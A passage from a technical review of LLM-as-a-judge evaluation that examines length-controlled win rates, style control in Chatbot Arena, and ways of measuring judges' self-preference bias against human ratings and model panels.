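| Raw | 0.0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Length-normalized | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |

The balanced version is easy to cheat because a few good answers can make up one of its two groups and so count for half the score.

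The penalty helps against truncation because it builds in an assumption that length doesn't matter much. It adds no information about whether a particular short answer lost because it was short or because it was bad.

### When a model never writes at the baseline's length

The regression needs some answers close to the baseline's length, or some shorter and some longer, to estimate how a model would do at equal length. Statisticians call this requirement positivity, or overlap. AlpacaEval's procedure does not check whether it is met.

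Suppose a model always writes much more than the baseline, so that L is close to 1 on every instruction, and wins 73% of the time. If we ignore the instruction term, θ and φ must add up to 1. With θ = 1 and φ = 0, the length-controlled win rate is 73%. With θ = 0 and φ = 1 it is 50%, and with θ = −1 and φ = 2 it is 27%. All three fit the verdicts equally well. The penalty on φ will favour the first, so a model that is wordy on every prompt could keep most of its lead, whether that lead comes from quality or length.

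In practice, answer lengths vary somewhat, and the regression extends the trend it finds to a length the model never used. Data from Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, show how unstable the result may be. The researchers had GPT-4 Preview answer the AlpacaEval instructions at five target lengths and compared these answers with the model's ordinary ones, which averaged 364 words.

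| Target length (words) | Average length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1000 | 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

If the same model is about equally good at every length, the adjustment works roughly as it should for the first four targets. Between the last two, the raw win rate falls by 4 points and the adjusted rate by 18. The longest answers may well have been padded, but few of them can have been as short as the baseline's, so the adjusted 36.2% depends heavily on the assumed shape of the length term.

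### Matching the lengths beforehand

Hu and colleagues object to treating length as a nuisance. They propose that the quality a judge sees in an answer has two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and freedom from toxicity, and they define it as independent of length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with length. They measure it with conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the instruction.

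They tested the idea by prompting GPT-4 for different kinds of answer, with GPT-4 as the judge. An answer repeated three times, which added length but no information, won less than 50% of the time against the original. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also did badly. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. So this judge did not always favor length, and some of the advantage of longer answers probably came from what they contained.

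The decomposition explains less than it seems to, though, because desirability can be used to explain any result that information mass doesn't. When the 900-word answers did worse than the 700-word ones, Hu and colleagues suggested that excessive length had reduced desirability, for instance by making the answers less consistent. That is plausible, but it conflicts with defining desirability as independent of length. Entropy is also a poor guide to usefulness, since irrelevant text can have high entropy if it is surprising.

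AdapAlpaca is an alternative to regression that changes the baseline. GPT-4 writes five reference answers to each instruction, one in each 200-word band up to 1,000 words, and the judge compares a model's answer with the reference in the same band. The two answers are therefore similar in length before judging, so no extrapolation is needed.

To check it, Hu and colleagues recruited 25 people with expertise in language models and had five of them assess each part of the data. The table shows win rates for answers that three models wrote under a "concise" prompt and under an "enhanced" prompt asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

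| Answers | People, ordinary baseline | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched lengths | Judge, matched lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, concise | 10.8 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| GPT-4, enhanced | 66.7 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.7 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3 70B, enhanced | 53.5 | 42.6 | 51.6 | 50.9 |
| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 9.2 | 31.0 | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| Qwen1.5 72B, enhanced | 46.6 | 40.6 | 43.2 | 44.0 |

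Comparing the first two columns is unfair to the regression, because the people in the first column judged answers of unequal length and the regression estimates what would happen at equal length. Hu and colleagues make this comparison, find gaps of up to 24 points and conclude that length-controlled win rates are unreliable. Against the third column, which is a better test, the regression still overestimates the win rates of the concise answers, by 6 points for GPT-4, 18 for Llama and 22 for Qwen.

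But "equal length" can mean two things. AdapAlpaca shortens the baseline to match a concise answer. Dubois and colleagues estimate how the model would do if its answers were as long as the baseline's, which for a concise model means longer answers. Llama's concise answers won about 7% of the time against equally short references. When Llama was given no instruction about length, its answers won 34.3% of the time against the ordinary baseline. The length-controlled estimate of 25.7% is between the two, and which one it should match depends on whether the reader wants to measure the quality of Llama's short answers or of the model in general.

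Matching has a weakness too, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, because it assumes that the reference stays equally good at every length. A reference answer that has to fill 900 words on a simple question will probably contain padding. A wordy model's answer is then compared with another wordy answer, and the model isn't penalized for wasting the reader's time.

AdapAlpaca can help check whether a higher win rate comes only from longer answers. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, tends to make answers longer. It raised the win rate of the 70-billion-parameter TÜLU 2 model by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and by 7.0 points on AdapAlpaca, which compares answers of similar length. So most of the improvement did not depend on differences in length between the compared answers, although the extra text may still have added useful content.

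### Style control in Chatbot Arena

In August 2024, a few months after Dubois and colleagues used Chatbot Arena's ranking as their standard, the Arena's researchers began to adjust that ranking for length. They had concluded that length and formatting strongly affected the votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang call the method style control in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*.

The Arena rates models with the Bradley-Terry formula. Style control adds four differences between the two answers to this formula: their length and their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Li and colleagues divide the difference in length by the combined length of both answers, so 20 extra tokens (words or word fragments) matter much more in a 20-token answer than in a 500-token one. Length was the dominant factor. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the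 leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose.

Style control uses the same length coefficient for every model, unlike AlpacaEval's regression. This eases the overlap problem, because other models' answers help estimate the effect of length for a model that is always wordy. But it also assumes that extra length has the same effect for every model. If one model's long answers are thorough and another's are repetitive, style control deducts the same amount from both for the same extra length.

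Li and colleagues warn that length and substance may go together for reasons the regression can't account for. On a reasoning question, for example, writing out the steps may make an answer both longer and more likely to be right. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) added emoji and emotional tone to the adjustment, and warned that tone and quality may be linked in the same way.

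*RSI Arena* (2026) reports that the Arena has shown the adjusted ranking by default since May 2025. It also fitted the same kind of model to its own votes and got a length coefficient of 0.169 in one stage and 0.394 in another, compared with the 0.249 that the Arena published in 2024. The 0.169 estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero. An adjustment should therefore use a coefficient estimated from the votes being adjusted, since one from other prompts and voters may not apply.

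The model-judged benchmark Arena-Hard-v2 also includes a length feature in its Bradley-Terry fit. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) used this benchmark to evaluate a training method that discourages needless length. After length control, the method scored 17.3 on hard prompts and training for quality alone scored 16.6, with overlapping margins of error. Training for quality alone produced much longer answers. If some of the extra length was useful, the adjustment removed a real advantage, and the near tie overstates the relative quality of the method's shorter answers.

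The most thorough recent test of style control uses human votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works like Chatbot Arena. Adjusting for formatting, length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. GPT-5.3 rose by 43 places and gpt-oss-120b fell by 48.

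The separate effect of length was hard to isolate, because longer answers also contain more bold text and lists. The effect was also larger among shorter answers, where an increase of one standard deviation in the length difference went with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer ones. This pattern could arise because short answers often leave out something useful, or because a bias toward length weakens as answers get longer.

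Zilinskas and colleagues then asked whether the adjustment brought the ranking closer to results on tests that don't use votes. The raw ranking correlated at 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, over the 38 models that appeared in both. Adjusting for formatting lowered this to 0.703, and the full adjustment, including length, lowered it to 0.635. The fully adjusted ranking also correlated less well than the raw ranking with five of the six other benchmarks. Many of these comparisons involved only 10 to 17 models, and for the formatting adjustment the differences were within the margin of error. Capability tests also miss much of what makes an answer good, such as whether a reader can follow it.

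So there is no sign here that style control brings the ranking closer to capability, and there is a hint that adjusting for length may remove some of the ranking's information about capability. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, so that readers can see which models' positions depend on the adjustment. They say that testing whether the difference is bias would require varying an answer's presentation while holding its content fixed.

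## Human ratings as the measure of true quality

Length regressions like that of Dubois and colleagues adjust a judge's verdicts without measuring the quality of the answers. If people have rated the same answers, a researcher can adjust for quality itself by taking answers that people rated equally good and checking whether the judge scores its own higher than the rest. If it does, the researcher counts the difference as self-preference bias, though errors in the human ratings can make this estimate wrong.

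### Comparing a judge's verdicts with human votes

Zheng and colleagues compared the verdicts of model judges with those of 58 expert raters, mostly graduate students, on six models' answers to the MT-Bench questions. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when it was the judge than when the human raters were, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher. Zheng and colleagues considered this early comparison inconclusive.

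A gap like GPT-4's can arise without any bias if the judge makes fewer random mistakes than people do. Excluding ties, two human raters agreed on 81% of the MT-Bench comparisons, and GPT-4 agreed with a human rater on 85%. If everyone's mistakes are independent and equally likely on every pair, these figures imply that a person picks the better answer about 89% of the time and GPT-4 about 94%. At those rates, if a model's answers really are better in 90% of its comparisons, people will give it a win rate of 81% and an unbiased GPT-4 will give it 85%. A more accurate judge therefore widens the measured lead of any strong model, including itself. But even a judge that never made a mistake would add at most 11 points this way, so this can't explain all of Claude-v1's gap.

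Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used human votes pair by pair instead of comparing overall win rates. Their data were 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, each with two models' answers and a human vote. Eight of the models acted as judges, and the researchers averaged each judge's scores over both answer orders. For pairs that include one of the judge's own answers, they define

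bias = P(judge picks its own answer | voter preferred it) − P(judge picks the other answer | voter preferred the other).

GPT-4 agreed with the voter in 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs where the voter preferred GPT-4's answer, but in only 118 of the 278 pairs where the voter preferred the other answer. Its bias is the difference between these two rates, 0.945 − 0.425 = 0.52, the highest of the eight models. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B also had a clear positive bias, while three of the weaker models slightly underrated their own answers.

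Wataoka and colleagues found that when GPT-4 and human voters disagreed about which of two answers was better, the cause was often a difference in style rather than a factual error. In one case, a user had asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 simply listed some, while GPT-4 first explained that, as a language model, it couldn't see the objects around the user, and then gave its list. The voter preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own.

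But an unbiased judge could produce almost the same figures. This would happen if GPT-4's answer were really better in 94% of the pairs, voters picked the better answer 92.5% of the time, and the judge picked it 95% of the time, regardless of which model wrote it.

| | GPT-4, observed | Unbiased judge in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the voter preferred GPT-4's answer | 87.6% | 87.4% |
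| Judge agrees when the voter preferred GPT-4's answer | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| Judge agrees when the voter preferred the other answer | 42.5% | 44.6% |
| Bias | 0.52 | 0.50 |

In the example, GPT-4's answers are nearly always better, so more than half of the votes against them are mistakes. A good judge will disagree with those mistaken votes. Saito and colleagues' score for length bias has the same problem, since it can be well above zero for a perfect judge.

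A score of 0.52 is not enough to establish that GPT-4 was biased. The example doesn't show that it was unbiased either, because nobody knows how often its answers were really better, and voters probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs. The assumed voter accuracy of 92.5% isn't pessimistic, since the agreement among the MT-Bench experts implied about 89%.

### Perplexity as an explanation

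Wataoka and colleagues also looked for what a judge might be responding to when nobody tells it who wrote an answer. They suspected perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. If the model assigns probabilities p₁, …, pₙ to the n tokens of an answer, the perplexity is

exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n).

A perplexity of 5 means roughly that the model was as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones. Text that is familiar to a model has low perplexity.

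For each pair of answers, the researchers computed the difference in the judge's perplexity. They grouped the pairs by this difference and compared the judge's choices with the voters' choices in each group. Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B, Koala-13B and oasst-pythia-12b favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than the voters did.

They then held the difference in perplexity fixed and compared pairs that included the judge's own answer with pairs that did not. For the same four judges, authorship made little difference. Every judge also assigned lower perplexity, on average, to its own answers than to other models' answers. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that judges favour their own answers because they are familiar, and favour equally familiar answers by other models just as much.

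Random mistakes by voters are a weaker objection here. A judge can track quality more closely than voters do only if it is more accurate, and these four models were poor judges. Their stronger response to perplexity is therefore good evidence that they and the voters used different criteria.

The main gap in the analysis is the absence of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, whose perplexities the researchers could not obtain. GPT-4 had by far the largest measured bias, so whether familiarity explains it remains unknown. Wataoka and colleagues added Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, whose judgments also followed perplexity more than people's did. But those models had written none of the answers, so the result is not direct evidence about self-preference.

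Perplexity may also be a proxy for some other feature that makes an answer better, as Awuni and colleagues cautioned about their own similar finding. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* still describes the sources of self-preference as contested, citing both the familiarity account and earlier evidence that models better at recognising their own writing also favour it more.

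### A regression on human scores

Comparing a judge's marks with human marks can also mislead if the judge is simply generous. A judge that adds 0.1 to every mark will score its own answers above the human ratings, but it will do the same for everyone else's. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use a regression that allows for this:

judge's score = α + δ + βS + γ·own + λ·family + η + ε.

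S is the average human score for the answer. The other terms are:

- α, a baseline common to all judges.
- δ, the judge's leniency, or how much higher or lower it scores everything.
- β, how much the judge's score rises when the human score rises by 1.
- γ, the self-preference bias. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise.
- λ, the family bias. "Family" is 1 if a different model from the judge's family wrote the answer, and 0 otherwise.
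- η, an adjustment for each aspect of quality, since judges may be more generous than people about conciseness, say, but not about correctness.
- ε, random error.

In the researchers' illustration, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the remaining terms are zero. If people score two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.40 to the other model's answer and 0.65 to its own.

The Amazon Web Services team took 596 prompts for question answering and summarization from six existing collections. Three Claude models, two GPT models, two Llama 3 models and two Mistral models answered each prompt. Three trained raters scored each of the 5,364 answers for completeness, conciseness, logical robustness, logical correctness, helpfulness and faithfulness to the source. The nine models then judged the answers on the same scales.

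GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 Turbo showed positive self-preference bias. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost none, and Llama 3 8B had a negative bias. GPT and Claude judges also gave extra credit to other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

The effects were small, at around 0.02, and most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0. When the leading models are this close, a bias of 0.02 could still change which one ranks first.

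Self-preference bias also varied between aspects of quality, which these averages don't show. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more of it on logical correctness than on other aspects. Llama 3 8B rated the faithfulness of its own answers particularly harshly, although the human raters saw hardly any difference in faithfulness between models. Most judges also had a larger self-preference bias on open-ended questions than on summaries. The researchers couldn't tell whether the type of task caused this difference, because the summarization data were older and may have been in the judges' training data.

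Spiliopoulou and colleagues checked whether length could explain the results by adding a length term, similar to the one Dubois and colleagues used, to each judge's regression. The judges gave longer answers higher scores, but this association practically disappeared once the regression included the human scores. The estimates of self-preference and family bias hardly changed.

This is good evidence that the self-preference bias did not come from a difference in how strongly judges and people prefer longer text. The judges may still have had a length bias that the raters shared.

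The main results also held when the analysis used a regression for ordered categories, allowed a curved relationship between human and judge scores, or measured quality by other models' ratings. In an older set of answers rated by crowdworkers, both judges, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, showed positive self-preference bias.

### How random error in ratings creates a false bias

Human ratings contain random error, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that this can inflate their estimates. A short derivation shows by how much.

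Let Q be an answer's true quality, and let the human score be S = Q + e, where e is random error that averages zero. The reliability of the scores, r, is the share of their variance that comes from true quality, measured among answers by the same author. Suppose an unbiased judge's score rises by b when true quality rises by 1, and the true quality of its own answers is higher than that of other models' answers by D on average.

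1. A human score is partly luck, so the best estimate of an answer's quality lies between its score and its author's average quality. It is rS + (1 − r) × (the author's average quality).
2. Take two answers with the same human score, one by the judge and one by another model. The first part of the estimate is the same for both. The second part is higher for the judge's answer by (1 − r)D.
3. The judge's answer is therefore better than its human score suggests, relative to the other answer. An unbiased judge will score it higher by b(1 − r)D, on average.
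4. The regression compares answers with equal human scores, so it attributes this difference to authorship and reports

false self-preference bias = b(1 − r)D.

Suppose r is 0.54, b is 1 and the judge's answers are better by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. The false bias is then 0.46 × 0.4, or about 0.18 points, which is almost half of the judge's real lead.

The value 0.54 comes from the study's own figures, although the conversion is only illustrative. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters, with 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It averaged 0.28 over the six aspects of quality. If we treat alpha as the reliability of a single rater, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters as

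kα / (1 + (k − 1)α).

With three raters and an alpha of 0.28, this is 0.84 / 1.56 = 0.54.

| Aspect of quality | Krippendorff's alpha | Illustrative reliability of three raters | Share of a real lead that would appear as bias (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.47 | 0.73 | 27% |
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.73 | 27% |
| Logical correctness | 0.31 | 0.57 | 43% |
| Conciseness | 0.15 | 0.35 | 65% |
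| Faithfulness | 0.15 | 0.35 | 65% |
| Logical robustness | 0.14 | 0.33 | 67% |

An alpha of 0.54 may be too low. Spiliopoulou and colleagues point out that alpha is unreliable when nearly all ratings are the same, and that all three raters agreed 81% of the time. But high agreement is also easy to get with such uniform ratings. Three raters who each gave the top mark at random 93% of the time would all agree about 80% of the time.

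A second, more expert team rated 210 of the answers, and the rank correlation between the two teams' averages was only 0.33. If both teams were equally reliable, that would suggest their reliability was even lower than 0.54.

The formula for false bias applies to any feature correlated with quality, including length. If the judges scored longer answers higher only because those answers were better, controlling for human scores with a reliability of 0.54 should have removed only about half of the association between length and the judges' scores. In the length check, controlling for them removed practically all of the association. Either the ratings were more reliable than 0.54, or the raters favored length more than the judges did, which offset the effect of the low reliability.

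With r at 0.54 and b at 1, a real lead (D) of only 0.04 over the other models would produce a false bias of 0.02, as large as the bias that Spiliopoulou and colleagues found. The direction of most of the results also fits this explanation. The formula gives a positive false bias when D is positive and a negative one when D is negative. Strong models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a positive bias, while Llama 3 8B, whose answers were among the weakest, had a negative one.

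When the researchers removed the weakest models' answers, the estimates of self-preference bias shrank slightly, but those for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed statistically significant. They suggest that the narrower range of quality left judges less room to favour their own answers. The false bias would probably shrink too, because removing weak rivals reduces each remaining model's lead.

Two results are harder to explain by random error. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a positive bias, although its answers were probably no better than the average of the nine models. Llama 3 8B was harshest on faithfulness, where the average human scores were almost equal, so D was close to zero. Some of the measured bias is therefore probably real disagreement between judges and raters, but the 0.02 for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could be largely due to random error.

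More ratings would help, but with an alpha of 0.28, it would take about 23 raters per answer to reach a reliability of 0.9. It is cheaper to estimate the reliability from the raters' disagreements and account for it in the regression with an errors-in-variables model.

### When the raters are biased too

Averaging over more raters removes random error but not a bias that the raters share. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) collected 90,000 human judgments of answers by 30 models in ten Indian languages, and had GPT-4 judge the same answers. In pairwise comparisons, both GPT-4 and the people tended to choose the longer answer. When it was 40 to 100 words longer, GPT-4 chose it about 60% of the time, and people chose it slightly more often. The preference weakened for larger differences, perhaps because very long answers in these languages often contained gibberish.

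The comparison shows that GPT-4 favored length slightly less than the human raters did. It doesn't show whether GPT-4 was biased against length or the people were biased towards it, because that depends on whose verdicts were right.

On other matters the human raters were probably the better standard. Watts and colleagues found that GPT-4 missed grammatical mistakes and made-up facts that people noticed. When both answers contained made-up facts, GPT-4 still picked a winner in 87% of cases, compared with 53% for people. The study's evidence of self-preference is that GPT-4's average rank was 1.4 places higher in its own verdicts than in the human ones, the largest rise among the 11 models compared. Part of that rise could come from GPT-4's errors about other models' answers, since a model also moves up a ranking when its rivals move down.

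More recent studies mostly find that judges favour length more than people do. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of models that hold spoken conversations, reports a 17.3% preference for longer answers among model judges and a 12.9% preference among people. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. On average, the judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time and the annotators 60.2%.

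For overall quality, the gap was close to zero when the answers differed in length by less than a quarter, and 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. In Hindi, the annotators favoured longer answers by 2.8 points more than the judges did, but this reversal disappeared when the researchers excluded three judges that often failed to give a usable verdict. The researchers also warn that length and content vary together.

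People's preference for longer answers is well documented. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that choosing the longer answer matches about 57% of human choices in both the Chatbot Arena and PRISM datasets. People may still be choosing well, because longer answers may be better more often than not. Experts are not obviously more reliable, since the lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues favoured the weaker legal work much more often when it was the longer of the two.

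Formatting raises the same difficulty. *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies* (2026), which is not the paper by Shi and colleagues, defines bias as a systematic preference that human readers do not share. Two people, one of them the first author, chose the answer with markdown formatting (such as headings and bold text) in 57% of their verdicts on 30 pairs. Four of the five model judges chose it more often, by 17 to 40 percentage points. The gap is large, but this definition would also count a judge as biased if it correctly detected an advantage that the two readers had missed.

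Human raters may also change their minds. When a rater in the MT-Bench study disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's judgment. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Some may have noticed a real mistake, and others may only have found GPT-4's explanation persuasive.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues note that their regression assumes judges and human raters share every bias except self-preference. When they differ in other biases, the estimate of self-preference can be distorted. For example, if a judge favors long answers more than the raters do but writes short ones, its length bias can hide a real self-preference bias. If it writes long answers, the regression can report a self-preference bias when the judge only favors length.

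Mikhailov and colleagues compared judges with both human annotators and other judges, and found self-preference of 5.2 to 11.0 points in nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a model from its own family. Family membership did not fully explain the effect, since GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but disfavoured GPT-4's by 7.0. Only one annotator labelled each pair, so the data cannot be used to estimate how well annotators agree or how much of the effect comes from random error in the labels.

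Studies of the newest judges often have no human ratings. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* tested judges including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on medical answers, but its results came out before physicians had finished their review, so it compares the judges only with one another.

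## Panels of other models as the measure of true quality

Human ratings are expensive as well as noisy. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* estimates that having three people rate each of 2,000 answers would cost $5,000 to $7,500. Two models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored all the answers for $77.81. Many researchers therefore measure quality with a panel of models that wrote none of the answers. The panel has no answers of its own to favour, so a judge's self-preference bias should appear as a difference between the judge's verdicts and the panel's.

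Shared biases can also make a model panel look more reliable than human raters. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.66, which the Spearman-Brown formula converts to a reliability of about 0.79 for their average. The same formula gave roughly 0.54 for the three human raters in the study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues. The formula treats everything the raters have in common as true quality, so if both models overrate long answers, they agree more often and the calculated reliability goes up.

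### The DBG score

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen and colleagues define the DBG score, the difference between a possibly biased judge and a "gold" judge:

DBG = the judge's win rate for its own answers − the panel's win rate for the same answers.

A positive score is meant to show self-preference bias. The panel consisted of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and the judges came from other model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2). Each judge compared its own answers with another model's on 500 prompts per dataset, with the two answers shown in both orders.

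The earlier comparison of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct motivates the score. Qwen gave its own answers 52.3%, Llama gave them 50.0%, and the panel gave them 54.5%. By the panel's standard, Qwen underrated itself by 2.2 points and Llama overrated itself by 4.5, although comparing the two judges only with each other might suggest that Qwen favours itself.

Differences this small are uncertain. If a judge and the panel pick different winners on a quarter of 500 prompts, the standard error of the DBG score is about 2.2 points, which is as large as Qwen's deviation.

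Chen and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5 judges of different sizes, each against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The DBG score fell from 41.7% for the model with 0.5 billion parameters to 2.1% for the one with 14 billion. They conclude that larger models are less biased and suggest that better judging ability may be the reason.

A judge with no bias could produce the same fall. Suppose the panel gives the smallest model's answers a win rate of 8%, and the model judges so poorly that it picks winners at random. It will choose its own answers 50% of the time, which gives it a DBG score of 42%. As models grow, they make fewer random mistakes and their answers win more often, and both changes lower the score. Random mistakes pull any win rate towards 50%, so they raise the DBG score of the weaker model in a pair and lower that of the stronger one.

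Evenly matched pairs are more informative, because random mistakes hardly move a win rate that is already near 50%. The panel gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, a 49.0% win rate against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, while the DeepSeek model gave itself 53.8%. That 4.8-point difference is probably not due to poor judgment, though it is only about twice the standard error estimated above.

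### Why DBG scores from different pairs are not comparable

As with order effects, the same bias changes fewer verdicts when the quality gap is large. In the logistic model of quality plus bias, a bias of 0.5 has these effects:

| Quality gap | Win rate from an unbiased judge | Win rate from the biased judge | DBG score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 18% | 6 points |
| 0 | 50% | 62% | 12 points |
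| 2 | 88% | 92% | 4 points |

A judge that scores 12 in an even pair may therefore be no more biased than one that scores 4 in an uneven pair. If the gap were the same on every prompt, converting both win rates to the logistic scale before subtracting would recover the bias of 0.5 in each row. Real gaps vary, so the conversion is only approximate.

Chen and colleagues record a full win whenever the judge gives an answer more than a 50% probability, however narrow the margin. Under this rule, a bias of 0.5 changes the result only on prompts where the judge's own answer is worse by less than 0.5. The score is 50 points if half the prompts fall in that range and zero if none do. The researchers defend the method as an approximation that works well when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, but a small bias changes no verdicts in those cases.

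### Checking the panel against people

To validate the panel, Chen and colleagues had people compare answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 prompts. The people preferred the larger model's answer on 63% of prompts, and the panel preferred it on 66%. The people and the panel agreed on 74% of individual prompts.

This is weaker support than it sounds. Two raters choosing at random with those same win rates would agree 54% of the time, and a rule that always picked the larger model would match the people 63% of the time. The 3-point difference between 63% and 66% is also imprecise. With disagreement on 26 of 100 prompts, its margin of error is about 10 points either way, larger than most of the DBG scores for big models.

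Both models in the check come from the Llama family, so the check can't show whether the panel favours one family's style over another's. The DBG scores for Qwen against Llama depend on whether the panel does.

Another panel did worse. Awuni and colleagues compared their four open-weight judges with two human annotators on 266 items where the annotators agreed. The panel matched the annotators on 57.1% of these items, while always giving the most common label would have matched them on 42.1%.

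### Answer Rank Bias

Some newer studies have every model judge every other model's answers, so the other judges serve as the panel. The medical study *The Judge Is Not Impartial* used eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions from practising American physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who wrote them. This produced 4,960 rankings. The main measure is

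Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the seven outside judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer.

Rank 1 is best, so a positive number means the author placed the answer higher than the others did. The average was 1.22 places, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.18 to 1.26. The average ranks in this table follow from the study's published win rates and overall rankings.

| Judge | Average rank it gave its own answers | Average rank from outside judges | Answer Rank Bias |
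|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

Random mistakes can't explain the strong models' positive scores, though they might explain the two Qwen scores. A judge that ranked at random would place its own answers 4.5th on average, so it would score about −2.5 if its answers were as good as Opus's and +2.5 if they were as weak as those of Qwen 3.8 27B.

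Like the DBG score, Answer Rank Bias depends on how good the answers are. The outside judges ranked Opus's answers second on average, so Opus could raise them by only about one place, and it did so almost every time. Its score of 0.97 is close to the maximum for answers ranked that high, so it doesn't show that Opus is less biased than Gemini 3.7 Flash.

The outside judges also favour their own answers, which affects the baseline. When a judge moves its own answer up by 1.2 places, it pushes the other seven down by 1.2 places in total, or about 0.17 each. An unbiased judge in this panel would therefore score about 0.17 on average, too little to explain the overall result.

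Raw marks can make a strict judge seem to underrate its own answers, and using ranks avoids this problem. GPT-5.6 Terra, which marks strictly, gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the outside judges did on a five-point scale, but it still ranked them above 93.7% of the competition.

The result persisted under several changes. The average was 1.26 places on 100 questions when the judges had no scoring criteria, and it barely changed when the researchers revealed the authors' names. In a second test, the same models played the physician in 200 simulated consultations, and the average ranged from 0.53 to 0.62 places, depending on conversation length.

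The study treats quality as cancelling out because every judge ranks the same answer. This removes any advantage a judge gets from writing good answers. But a judge that correctly gives credit for something the others don't will still get a positive score if its own answers tend to have it.

### Preference for a model's own family

Judges in the medical study also favoured answers by the other model from the same company. They ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. According to the study, this average may not show a family preference, because it includes each model's ranking of its own answers. But if models favoured only their own answers, averaging in the sibling's rankings would roughly halve the effect, to about 0.6. If the average weights each pair of judge and answer equally, 1.27 implies that models ranked their sibling's answers about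 1.2 places higher than judges from other families did, and their own about 1.4 places higher.

Awuni and colleagues tested family preference more directly, since no judge saw its own answers. Their four judges, one from each family, compared every pair of families in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total.

Awuni and colleagues measure the Qwen judge's bias by checking whether it supports Qwen's answers more than the other three judges support the same answers. Comparing the Qwen judge's support for Qwen's answers with its support for other families' answers would mix bias with quality, because Qwen wrote the best answers.

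| Family | Support from its own judge | That judge's average support for other families | Average support from the other judges | Difference between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 48.6% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 48.6% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |

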